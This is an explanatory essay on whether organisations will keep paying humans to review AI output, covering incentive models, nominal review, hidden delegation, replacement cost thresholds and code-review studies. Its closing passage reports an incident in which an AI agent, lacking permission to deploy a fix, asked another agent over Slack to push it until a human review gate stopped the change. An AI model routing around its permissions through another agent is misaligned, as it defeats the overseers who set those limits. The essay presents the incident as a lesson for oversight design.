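# Would Paying Humans to Verify AI Output Survive the Pressure to Automate Review?

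## What does it mean to pay humans for independent verification, and how could it fail?

Human verification of AI output means having a person check what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Code review is a well-documented example. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about nine in ten pull requests as AI-written. A reviewer can read the altered lines, run the tests, ask for a revision, or approve the change with a click. Careful reading takes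 far longer than clicking, and AI reviewers were soon commenting on most of the same changes. Would an organisation in that position keep paying for careful reading?

### Who counts as independent

Independent verification is checking by someone who did not produce the work and does not gain from its approval. Each condition excludes some people who look like reviewers. For example, a developer who instructs a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits software), reads its output and asks for corrections is doing useful work, but has also helped to produce the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of AI-written pull requests, cites earlier research in which people often steered or supervised the agent instead of independently reviewing its code.

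The second half is harder to satisfy. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the target counted merged pull requests, so a reviewer who delayed a change also kept down the number that the whole department was supposed to raise. A target like this gives reviewers a reason to approve changes even if nobody pays them for approvals.

Paid human verification means rewarding people for judging AI output on its merits. Automated review is checking done by an AI system, even if a person signs off afterwards. If an AI system examines a contract and a lawyer signs its findings unread, for example, the AI system did the review. Human reviewers can still use tools. An engineer can run a test suite, or ask an AI system to explain an unfamiliar function, and still reach her own judgement. She stops reviewing when she adopts the machine's verdict without examining the work, and outsiders often can't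 tell when this happens.

### What different kinds of pay reward

A reviewer paid a salary or an hourly rate earns the same for an hour of close reading as for an hour of clicking through tasks, so thoroughness depends on conscience and supervision. Time-based pay at least does not penalize slow work, but an employer can easily remove that advantage. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert, whom it calls Victoria, who worked for a leading AI laboratory through a talent broker. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, so working carefully could reduce her earnings.

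Paying reviewers per item directly rewards speed. Suppose an insurer has an AI system draft decisions on small claims and pays a reviewer $5 for each decision she checks. At ten minutes per decision she earns $30 an hour, and at two minutes she earns $150.

Paying reviewers for each approval rewards them for saying yes, which by definition destroys their independence. Few contracts would do this openly, but a bonus tied to throughput comes close. Paying for each error found rewards searching, which the insurer wants, but it also rewards presenting trivial issues as errors. And it makes a reviewer's income depend on how many errors there are, which she doesn't control, so she earns nothing for carefully reading a hundred sound decisions.

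A common variant pays a bonus whenever the finished item is correct. A reviewer who does nothing still collects the bonus every time the AI system was already right. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that pay based only on accuracy must grow without limit to keep reviewers working as AI errors become rare. Even when errors are more common, a bonus may do little to improve accuracy. In one experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who could earn a bonus for correct ratings were no more accurate overall than raters who could not, with or without AI assistance. Perhaps the raters were already trying, or the remaining errors were too hard for them, and in either case extra money would not help much.

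### Errors, effort and loss

The error rate, *p*, is the share of items reaching the human reviewer that are still wrong after any earlier tests. The detection rate, *q*, is the chance that the reviewer finds an error when there is one, and it rises with the reviewer's effort, *e*. The loss, *L*, is the harm done by one undetected error, and *w* is the cost of one human review.

Say the insurer's AI system drafts 1,000 decisions a month and 2% of them are wrong (*p* = 0.02), which makes 20 errors. A reviewer with a detection rate of 0.7 finds 14 of them and misses 6. If each missed error costs $1,000, the insurer loses $6,000 and pays $5,000 for the reviewing. Had nobody looked, it would have lost $20,000. In general the share of items that are still wrong after review is

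*p* × (1 − *q*),

which here is 0.02 × 0.3, or 6 in 1,000.

Yin and colleagues use the same expression, with *q* written as a function of effort. In their model, each additional unit of effort catches fewer errors than the last and burdens the worker more, and zero effort means submitting the AI system's output unchanged. They also assume that full effort catches every error, which overstates human reviewers' ability, because an underqualified person can try very hard and still miss a mistake. The expression also doesn't account for reviewers rejecting sound work.

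The insurer can count the 14 errors its reviewer reports but not the 6 she missed, at least until a customer complains. If she tires and her detection rate falls to 0.2, she reports only 4 errors and misses 16. The monthly figures then look better, and a manager could easily conclude that the AI system had improved. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions such as patent offices and courts, Naito (2026) makes the general point that institutions observe and respond to only the errors their reviewers detect.

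### Why effort slips

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work but cannot see how hard the agent tries. The insurer can see an approval but not how carefully the reviewer read before giving it, so it has to tie pay to something visible, such as hours, items or results. The reviewer bears the whole burden of her effort, while most of the benefit goes to the insurer.

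Reviewers may skip independent verification without being lazy in the ordinary sense. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI system's advice or work out the answer, and who weighs the expected reward against the effort. She may accept the advice even when her own answer would be more likely to be right. If she would be right 92% of the time and the AI 90%, the gain of two percentage points may not be worth the effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by the operations scholars Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, concludes that managers who require a human in the loop can create an illusion of control if they leave pay and accountability unchanged.

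Even a reviewer with every reason to try may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine proposes and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The principal-agent account explains the effort result just as well, and the two causes are hard to distinguish in practice.

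The size of the bias varies a good deal. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put its frequency at about 7% in a study of pathologists, who seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. In the online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information, but they still put in less effort when the AI was confident.

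Seeing the machine's answer first can compromise a reviewer's independence even when the reviewer does check the output. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave some of its 410 annotators labels suggested by a language model, in tasks where the right label is partly a matter of opinion. The suggestions made the annotators more confident but not faster, and shifted their pattern of labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded the model against those labels, it scored much higher than it did against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, because its suggestions had increased the agreement.

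### Three ways the arrangement can end

The most obvious way it could fail is open replacement, where the organisation stops paying people to review some or all of the work and gives the job to a machine. The company in the opening case, where human review was already losing ground, did this late in the study when it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. An insurer that did the same would save its $5,000 a month and accept the machine's detection rate, which might be higher or lower than 0.7.

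Openly replacing human reviewers with AI is at least fairly visible, though public records can mislead. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined AI-written pull requests in popular software projects. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, 7,625 had reviews only from AI agents. Another 20,621 had no recorded review, but according to the study, maintainers may have inspected some of these without leaving a comment.

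Under nominal review, the person is still paid but approves the work without examining it. The insurer still spends $5,000, but the detection rate drops to nearly zero and all 20 errors go through. The usual explanation is overload. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Its literature survey finds repeated warnings that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation, in which repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex and, over time, may lose the skill to review substantively.

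Naito reduces the overload argument to arithmetic. If the number of items multiplied by the time a proper review takes exceeds the hours reviewers have, they must skip some items or read all of them less thoroughly. The model is uncalibrated, but Naito cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When examiners won promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

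Nominal review is hard to prove from outside. He and colleagues separate reviews that contain a human-written comment from silent approvals, which is about as much as a log can show. A silent approval may come from someone who read every line and found nothing wrong. Nominal review can also happen when reviewers aren't overloaded. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, a contractor who had trained models for several firms admitted to sometimes ignoring the answers and choosing at random, or picking the worst one on purpose.

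In hidden delegation, a person paid to review hands the judging to an AI system without saying so. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology site 404 Media, reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost the work for doing this. According to IBTimes Australia's account of the investigation, one worker said that dismissals happened "all the time". Mercor, a firm that supplies such workers, said that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has done it. The evidence comes from internal documents and a handful of anonymous workers, so it does not show how common the practice is. Some assignments reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, but nothing shows that the dismissed workers were on those assignments.

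Catching hidden delegation also depends on human judgement. The internal guidelines described AI detectors as unreliable and told auditors of other contractors not to use them, but to look for an overall pattern that might include repetitive phrasing and suspiciously quick work. Hidden delegation is also a problem in academic reviewing, which is unpaid. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had one policy that banned language models in reviewing and another that permitted them. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers broke rules they had explicitly accepted. These were reciprocal reviewers, who review because they have submitted papers of their own, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a penalty. The offence was concealing the use of AI, since the conference also had a policy under which reviewers could use it openly.

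Hidden delegation can harm the insurer even if the machine finds more errors in a given batch of claims than the person would have. The insurer is paying a human price without knowing which detection rate it has bought, and it may have dropped other safeguards because it believed a person was checking. Naito adds that a probabilistic system used as a verifier also needs verifying, so a person who approves something based only on the system's result is certifying work that nobody has reviewed.

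### What survival requires

Paid human verification survives where people are still paid for it, still examine the work, and can change the outcome by their judgement. Openly replacing reviewers ends the pay, while nominal review and hidden delegation keep the pay but remove the examination. Even a diligent reviewer may be unable to change the outcome. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that an approval step may only record that someone clicked before an action they could not alter. She found a version of this in her own system, where missing components let scripts bypass the queue in which they should have waited for a person.

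Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a stricter account of what the reviewer needs. She must have causal power (she can stop or change the action), epistemic access (she can get the information to understand it), self-control (she can decide freely), and fitting intentions (which include being willing to make the effort). The framework is conceptual and, as Jarmak notes, Sterz and colleagues did not validate it empirically. It does show how pay affects the quality of a review. A penalty for running over time reduces self-control, and a reward for throughput works against fitting intentions.

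Some of this can be tested directly. Jarmak recommends deliberately rejecting an action in a contained environment and checking that it does not execute by any route. Payroll records show whether anyone is still paying the reviewers. It is much harder to tell whether a reviewer examined the work, because a careful approval and an empty one look the same in the record.

The number of reviewers is a poor guide to whether paid human verification has survived. Suppose an insurer lets a machine check 900 routine claims and pays people to study the 100 largest. Paid human verification survives for those 100, provided that a reviewer's refusal stops the payment. It has not survived at an insurer with forty reviewers who approve whatever appears on the screen.

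## When does it pay an organisation to replace a human reviewer with a machine?

An insurer that lets a machine check its routine claims and pays people to study only the largest has weighed, at least roughly, the cost of human review against the losses it prevents. The cost of a human review is known, but the review prevents a loss only when there is an error to find and the reviewer finds it. Machine reviewers affect this calculation by offering a cheaper check and by leaving fewer errors for people to catch.

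### What each kind of review costs

The price gap is widest for short documents. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues asked lawyers, billing specialists and six language models to check 50 legal invoices for charges that broke the client's billing rules. The people took 194 to 316 seconds per invoice, at an average cost of $4.27. The fastest model took 3.6 seconds, and the models cost between a fraction of a cent and 13 cents per invoice. An earlier study by the same group, *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), put the cost of reviewing a contract at $74 for a junior lawyer and about 2 cents for a model.

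The invoice study comes from Onit, which sells legal software, and some of its invoices were synthetic. The researchers also refined their prompts over several rounds, and a price of a fraction of a cent can't include much of that work. But even if the most expensive model cost ten times its stated price, it would still be far cheaper than a person.

The comparison is less one-sided for code. *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (2025) reports that human review took five to seven minutes per pull request on a company's industrial projects, while language models took under one minute. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour (an assumed figure), a human review costs $8 to $12. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a commercial service in which several AI agents examine a pull request together, gives an average price of $15 to $25 per review and an average time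 of 20 minutes. An organisation that runs the service after every revision pays for each run.

So a thorough machine review can cost more than a quick human one, but the agents read the change against the whole codebase, which an engineer can't do in six minutes. There are also cheaper products. Codacy, which sells such tools itself, reports in *AI Code Review Cost Per Pull Request* (2026) that one run of Bugbot, a reviewer from the software firm Cursor, typically costs $1 to $1.50.

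The cost of machine review also depends on how well the code is structured. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran four reviewing agents and one fixing agent over 465 AI-written pull requests, using three language models in turn. They measured cost in tokens, the units of text for which providers charge. For changes of the same size, the agents used 22% to 35% fewer tokens on typical well-structured code than on typical badly structured code, depending on the model. They took more steps on the badly structured code but did not leave more comments. The researchers did not assess whether the comments were correct, and one of them works for the company that sells the code-quality score they used.

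Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also point out that nobody has reported what automated review cost at the company where engineers had to double their output. Automated review overtook human review there, but without cost figures the case can't show whether the change saved money.

### When a human check is still worth buying

Where a machine check is cheap, an organisation will usually run it first and then decide whether to pay a person as well. In that case *p* covers only the errors that the machine missed. A human check cuts the expected loss on each item from *p* × *L* to *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, at a price of *w*. The human check is worth buying when the reduction in expected loss is larger than the price:

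*p* × *q* × *L* > *w*.

This example uses invented numbers for the insurer's more complicated claims. The AI system gets 2% of its draft decisions wrong, and a machine reviewer catches 60% of these errors, which leaves *p* at 0.8%. A human reviewer costs $30 per claim and finds 70% of the remaining errors. In 1,000 claims, she finds an average of 5.6 of the 8 remaining errors, at a total cost of $30,000. The insurer pays about $5,360 for each error she finds, so her work pays for itself only if an undetected error costs more than that.

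If the drafting system improves until only 0.5% of its decisions are wrong, the machine reviewer leaves 2 errors in 1,000 claims, and the human reviewer finds an average of 1.4 of them. The threshold rises to about $21,430, even though her skill and fee haven't changed.

| Situation | Errors reaching her, per 1,000 claims | Errors she finds | Smallest loss per error that justifies her $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
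| AI wrong 2% of the time, no machine reviewer | 20 | 14 | about $2,140 |
| AI wrong 2% of the time, machine reviewer first | 8 | 5.6 | about $5,360 |
| The same, but she finds only 20% of errors | 8 | 1.6 | $18,750 |
| AI wrong 0.5% of the time, machine reviewer first | 2 | 1.4 | about $21,430 |

The machine reviewer alone more than doubles the threshold. Its own threshold is much lower, since at $1 per claim it pays for itself once an error costs more than about $83.

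The third row shows how nominal review can lead to open replacement. A manager who learns that reviewers catch 1.6 errors per thousand claims may correctly conclude that they aren't worth $30 a claim. The reviewers may be catching so few because of a heavy workload or a bad pay scheme, and they might catch 5.6 under better conditions, but the manager can't learn that from the figures alone.

The rule overstates the human reviewer's value in some respects. It assumes that the insurer corrects every error she reports, and it ignores the cost of false alarms. It also assumes that she finds 70% of the errors that got past the machine, but her true rate will be lower if people and machines tend to miss the same errors. But the rule counts only the errors she finds. Her work is worth more than the rule implies if the insurer also uses her findings to repair the drafting system or to learn how often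 the machine reviewer fails.

Losses vary widely between items, so an organisation following the rule would rarely dismiss every reviewer. An error on a $2,000 claim is unlikely to cost $5,360, while an error on a $200,000 claim easily could. As AI systems improve, the insurer would raise the claim size at which it asks for a human check, and fewer reviewers would have work.

### Losses that fall on other people

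An organisation that applies the rule will normally count only the losses it expects to bear itself. Suppose a wrong decision on one of these claims does $10,000 of harm, of which the insurer bears $4,000 in corrections, complaints and lost business, and the claimant bears $6,000. A human check costs $30 and prevents an expected loss of $56 across both parties, so it is worth having. But the insurer's share of that $56 is only $22.40, which is less than the check costs, so the insurer drops it.

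Across 1,000 claims, the insurer saves $30,000 in review costs and takes on $22,400 of extra losses, so it gains $7,600. Claimants lose $33,600. Because the insurer has calculated its own costs correctly, better information about error rates would not change its decision. It would keep the reviewer only if it bore more than about 54% of the harm, and liability law is one way to raise the insurer's share.

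Who bears the loss also affects which errors an organisation looks for. An insurer pays the whole sum when its AI system wrongly approves a claim, but the claimant bears most of the loss when the system wrongly refuses one. If she never complains, the insurer keeps the money. An insurer that thought only of its own costs would therefore pay people to check approvals and have a machine check refusals, and it could still truthfully say that humans review its decisions.

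### Delay and competition

Waiting for a reviewer can take longer than the review itself. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report*, which draws on 8.1 million pull requests, rates a team as good if a pull request waits one to four hours before a reviewer picks it up. In the slowest category, the wait exceeds 16 hours. Reading takes only five to seven minutes, so nearly all of the delay is time in a queue. A machine review that takes 20 minutes would finish long before most people would have started.

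AI-written work also makes the review queue longer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output per engineer roughly doubled, and so did the load on each remaining human reviewer. *Agentic Code Review* cites March 2026 figures from the analytics firm Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. The median review duration rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. According to the essay, reviewers couldn't keep up, and nobody decided to stop reviewing. Other changes in those teams over the same period may account for part of these increases.

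Delay adds to the price of the review in the replacement rule. If waiting for a person costs the insurer $20 per claim in lost business, the $30 check effectively costs $50, and the threshold in the main example rises from about $5,360 to about $8,930.

How much a delay costs an insurer depends partly on how fast its rivals are. If every insurer takes a week to settle a claim, a day in a reviewer's queue loses few customers. Once one insurer settles in minutes, that day becomes expensive for the others, even those that would have preferred to keep their reviewers. Each firm that drops human review therefore makes it more costly for the rest to keep it. Customers might prefer a slower, more careful insurer, but they would need a way to tell which insurers were more careful.

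*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that the marginal benefit of human code review has already fallen below its cost, because machine reviewers catch a growing share of defects while a human review costs as much as ever. It puts reviewing at 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations and calls the delay an "increasingly unacceptable tax on software teams". This is the replacement rule with a falling *p*, and the logic is sound.

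But whether the crossover has happened depends on *p*, *q* and *L*, which differ between projects, and the paper's argument that it has happened is general. The paper also overstates the case for machines by describing their reviews as instantaneous and deterministic. Anthropic's machine reviews take 20 minutes on average, and Gullstrand Heander and colleagues note that an agent given the same task twice may take different steps and cost a different amount, even at settings meant to remove randomness.

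### A model of the whole economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of what happens when many organisations make this decision at once. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) Every task in the model has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

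expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience.

Feedback delay is the time before anyone can see whether the work was right. It may be milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from running and years for an investment. Catalini and colleagues treat it as a cost because whoever approves the work remains responsible for it until then. An experienced reviewer can judge sooner but charges more. If wages rise faster than experience, hiring more experienced reviewers makes verification more expensive.

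A firm automates a task when a machine costs less than a human worker, and it can afford to verify the work when verification costs less than a set budget. The paper names the four kinds of task that result from combining these two conditions.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

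The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that humans can afford to verify. If machines can cheaply do 70% of tasks, people can afford to verify 50%, and 40% are in both groups, the gap is 20 percentage points. The runaway risk zone is larger, at 30%, because people can afford to verify 10% of tasks that machines can't yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge the difference and use the gap as a rough gauge of risk.

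The paper predicts a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can verify. Firms can keep adding computing power, but people gain experience only through practice, and firms are automating the routine work on which junior staff used to learn. Reviewers also help to replace themselves, because their corrections and comments become training data that makes their own field cheaper to automate. The paper calls this the codifier's curse. An organisation that pays for careful human verification is therefore also paying for data that can train a better machine reviewer.

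In this model, deploying unverified work can be rational for a firm for the same reason that the insurer dropped its reviewer. The firm weighs the revenue from its AI agents against the costs of verification, computing and liability, and as its liability approaches zero, so does its spending on verification. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's verification helps others by producing tools, precedents and knowledge about safety. No firm is paid for that benefit, so each verifies too little. If buyers can't tell verified work from unverified work, the unverified work drives out the verified work because it is cheaper.

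In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray reports Catalini and colleagues' view that competitive pressure gives some companies a motive to deploy systems before people have fully checked them. Competition could also encourage checking. Where someone has to pay for failures, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete on their ability to insure the results, and an insurer of AI output has a reason to want it checked. The researchers predict that experts in fields such as health care, finance and defence will keep their jobs, though they will mostly check samples.

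The main version of the model takes wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and assumes that people get less practice as automation spreads. It also assumes that when one AI system checks another, shared blind spots make the result much less reliable than it looks. The size of this loss of reliability is also assumed, without supporting data.

Under the replacement rule, the most an organisation should budget for a check is *p* × *q* × *L*, counting only the losses it bears. That amount shrinks as AI errors become rare, so a task can move into the runaway risk zone because there is less to find, even if it is no harder to verify. Catalini and colleagues accept that better-behaved agents make verification less urgent. But their production equation gives unverified work no productive value, whereas 992 of the insurer's 1,000 claims were right before any person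 looked at them. Skipping a check is sometimes sensible, and the model overstates the danger of doing so.

Nobody appears to have tested the model. Catalini and colleagues call its predictions testable, but they only sketch several of the extensions and leave the full treatment to a later version. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) still described it in June as a working paper. The evidence Catalini and colleagues cite, such as falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, fits their account of lost experience but doesn't show that verification has suffered. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, asked in his newsletter *Import AI 447* whether parts of the paper were "theory slop". He thought the economic theory was there more for show than to support the argument, and that some of the paper read like AI-generated text, though he admitted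 he couldn't know.

His doubt does little to weaken the claim about private incentives, which depends only on the arithmetic of the insurer's $22.40. It is a stronger objection to the forecast of an economy-wide drift into unverified work, which depends on the untested parts.

### Whether AI makes checking cheaper too

Catalini and colleagues assume that verification will stay expensive because it requires human time and experience. The economist Tom Cunningham, in *LLM verification* (2025), expects AI to lower the cost of verification as well. He predicts that documents will come with a checklist of what several language models have confirmed, such as the accuracy of the factual claims and the consistency of the argument. Programmers already ask for tests along with a program, and mathematicians use software to check formal proofs. Cunningham thinks the practice will spread to legal memos,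 tax returns and insurance decisions, and that language models may be better at reviewing work than at writing it.

He sketches two models, which he calls "very hasty". In the first, readers judge a document by a mixture of its quality and its polish. If AI only makes polish easier to produce, polished work stops being a sign of good work and readers rely on the author's reputation instead. If AI also makes quality easier to observe, they need reputation less. In the second, someone has many ideas and must spend resources to find out how good each one is. The more ideas she has, the more she gains from easier inspection, so making ideas easier to generate increases the value of making them easier to verify, and vice versa.

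Cunningham's post is a prediction with some supporting theory but no data. If he is right, the world will do far more checking than it does now, but we still don't know who will be paid for it. A checklist could help a human reviewer by breaking a long document into small questions. Suppose it cuts the cost of the insurer's human check from $30 to $10. If nothing else changes, the threshold falls from about $5,360 to about $1,790, and many more claims justify a person's attention. But the same technology would probably improve the machine reviewer too. If the machine now catches 90% of errors instead of 60%, only 2 in 1,000 claims are still wrong when they reach a person, and the threshold rises to about $7,140. Fewer claims would then justify a $10 human check than justified a $30 one before.

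Cunningham and Catalini disagree less than they seem to about which work will stay expensive to verify. Cunningham argued in an earlier post that language models make reputation less important where human judgement decides what is right, and more important where the answer depends on facts about the world that are costly to discover. That resembles Catalini and colleagues' feedback delay. One of Cunningham's examples is an insurance decision, which a model could compare with close precedents using only the files. But the files may not show whether the roof was already leaking before the storm, and sending someone to look costs about as much as it ever did.

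## What has happened to human review where organisations were free to automate it?

Software companies mostly decide for themselves how to review code, and their review platforms record who commented on a change and who approved it. That makes software the best place to see what organisations do when they are free to automate review. The most detailed case comes from He and colleagues, who traced 196,212 pull requests over 28 months at a company that asked its engineers to double their output. The company set no limit on what engineers could spend on AI coding tools, so cost did little to slow automation there.

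### One company over 28 months

Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking the human share soon after the company announced its target. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. Throughout the period, humans approved about half of all pull requests without commenting.

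The total amount of human reviewing increased, which these percentages don't show. By April 2026 engineers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled. The table applies the study's rounded shares to those volumes, on the assumption that the starting shares still held in early 2025.

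| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but only about one in eight of the additional pull requests got a human comment. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month both before and after the change, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers had little spare time to do more, because they were engineers who were also producing twice as many pull requests of their own and were active, on average, on only about one extra day a month.

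Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. They were about as likely as the others to get a human review.

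Careful review also stayed slow. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The same measure for all pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them received no human comment, so a manager watching only the overall figure would have concluded that review was getting faster.

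The company's quality figures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Developers who made AI-labelled changes were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature. They appear to have been busier overall, without spending a larger share of their effort on repairs.

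He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they give several reasons why it can't rule out harm to quality. The AI label may have gone to safer changes. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, and reverts fell as a share of pull requests only because the number of pull requests rose faster. Reverts and quick fixes also miss defects that surface later, service failures, and code that becomes harder to maintain. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, where some of those problems might have appeared. A steady merge rate is even weaker evidence, because lenient or automated reviewers were by then deciding what to merge.

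The researchers describe the review trends without estimating how much of the change the target caused, because a single company's history can't show that. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable setting for AI. Still, its managers saw a large increase in output and no visible increase in errors, so they had little reason to bring human review back.

### Open-source projects

Automated review is now common well beyond one company. According to GitHub figures cited in *Agentic Code Review*, GitHub Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews, and more than one in five reviews on GitHub involve an agent.

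Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied how much people still review in open-source AI projects, whose code and review records are public. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 across 2,135 repositories (collections of code) belonging to 224 organisations. By the end, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI use, and the true share is higher because many tools leave no trace.

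Human reviewers looked at about 80% of the merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI, much the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappears when each project is weighted by its number of active contributors instead of its number of pull requests, with both rates at about 78% in June 2026. The lower average therefore seems to come from projects that merge large numbers of AI-assisted changes, while the project where a typical contributor works reviews both kinds about equally often.

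In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand changed lines on the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest.

Most of this decline comes from larger pull requests. Going by the paper's monthly totals, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Human comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1. Some of the added lines may not have needed reading, since the count includes generated files and code copied from elsewhere. AI reviewers may also have raised points that people would otherwise have made. Bodkin and colleagues use the results to argue for audits of whether developers understand their AI-written code, but they call the decline only suggestive of reduced attention.

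Review rates fell most among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their share of merged pull requests rose from under 5% to about 15%, while the share of their work that a person reviewed fell from about half to about 20%. In projects that were active throughout the study, the reviewed share fell less, to 44%. The researchers selected these accounts by volume alone and did not establish how much AI they used. Still, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, the work that people mostly don't review was growing fastest.

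In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) report far less human review of AI-assisted work. Among merged pull requests that a person had submitted with an AI agent's help, 79% had no review or comment from any other person, compared with 19.8% of pull requests that people wrote alone in the same projects over the same period. For AI-assisted pull requests whose submitter had no earlier code in the project, the figure was 87%, and those pull requests were merged after a little over four hours on average.

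By contrast, fewer than 2% of the merged pull requests that AI agents submitted from their own accounts lacked human feedback. Part of the difference probably comes from who counts as the author. If someone submits an agent's work under her own name, she is the author, so her comments don't count as outside feedback. If the agent submits the work itself, her instructions to it can count as a human review. In both cases she is reviewing her own project, so the review isn't independent.

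Gao and colleagues suspect that people used AI mainly for easy tasks, which would need less review, but they did not test this. They also did not link different usernames belonging to the same person, so some apparent newcomers may have been established contributors.

Some projects have used their freedom to insist on human involvement. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, which found AI policies in 118 of them. About three-quarters of those policies, covering fewer than 90 projects, required human involvement. They may require the contributor to understand and take responsibility for the work without specifying whether anyone independent must check it.

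### What AI developers say about their own code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

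The test shows that machine review can catch some bugs that the human process misses. The sample contained only bugs of that kind, so the test didn't measure how many of the bugs that people did catch would have got past the machine. It therefore doesn't show that machine review could replace the human process.

Human review at Anthropic may have been thin even before the company adopted its automated review system. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which launched a commercial version of the system, reports that 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive review comments before the change and 54% did afterwards. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect, but that figure doesn't count the errors it missed. The product won't approve pull requests, which the announcement describes as "still a human call".

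Anthropic lets Claude review and merge changes in some codebases, while others require strict human approval. Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that it reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". When Claude reviews and merges a change, the system logs the reasons, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A new AI reviewer starts by posting comments for a person to approve, and Anthropic's staff test it by submitting malicious changes.

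This is close to what the replacement rule predicts, since people still review the items where an error would do the most harm. The sample also lets Anthropic learn how often the machine fails. But Clinton doesn't say what share of changes Claude approves, how large the sample is or what it has found, so outsiders can't tell how much human checking remains.

One incident Clinton describes shows how a person with the power to refuse can help. After a model upgrade, an agent that investigated service problems found a fix it had no permission to deploy, so it asked another Claude agent over Slack to push it. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concludes that a company should restrict what agents can access and do, rather than rely on instructions.

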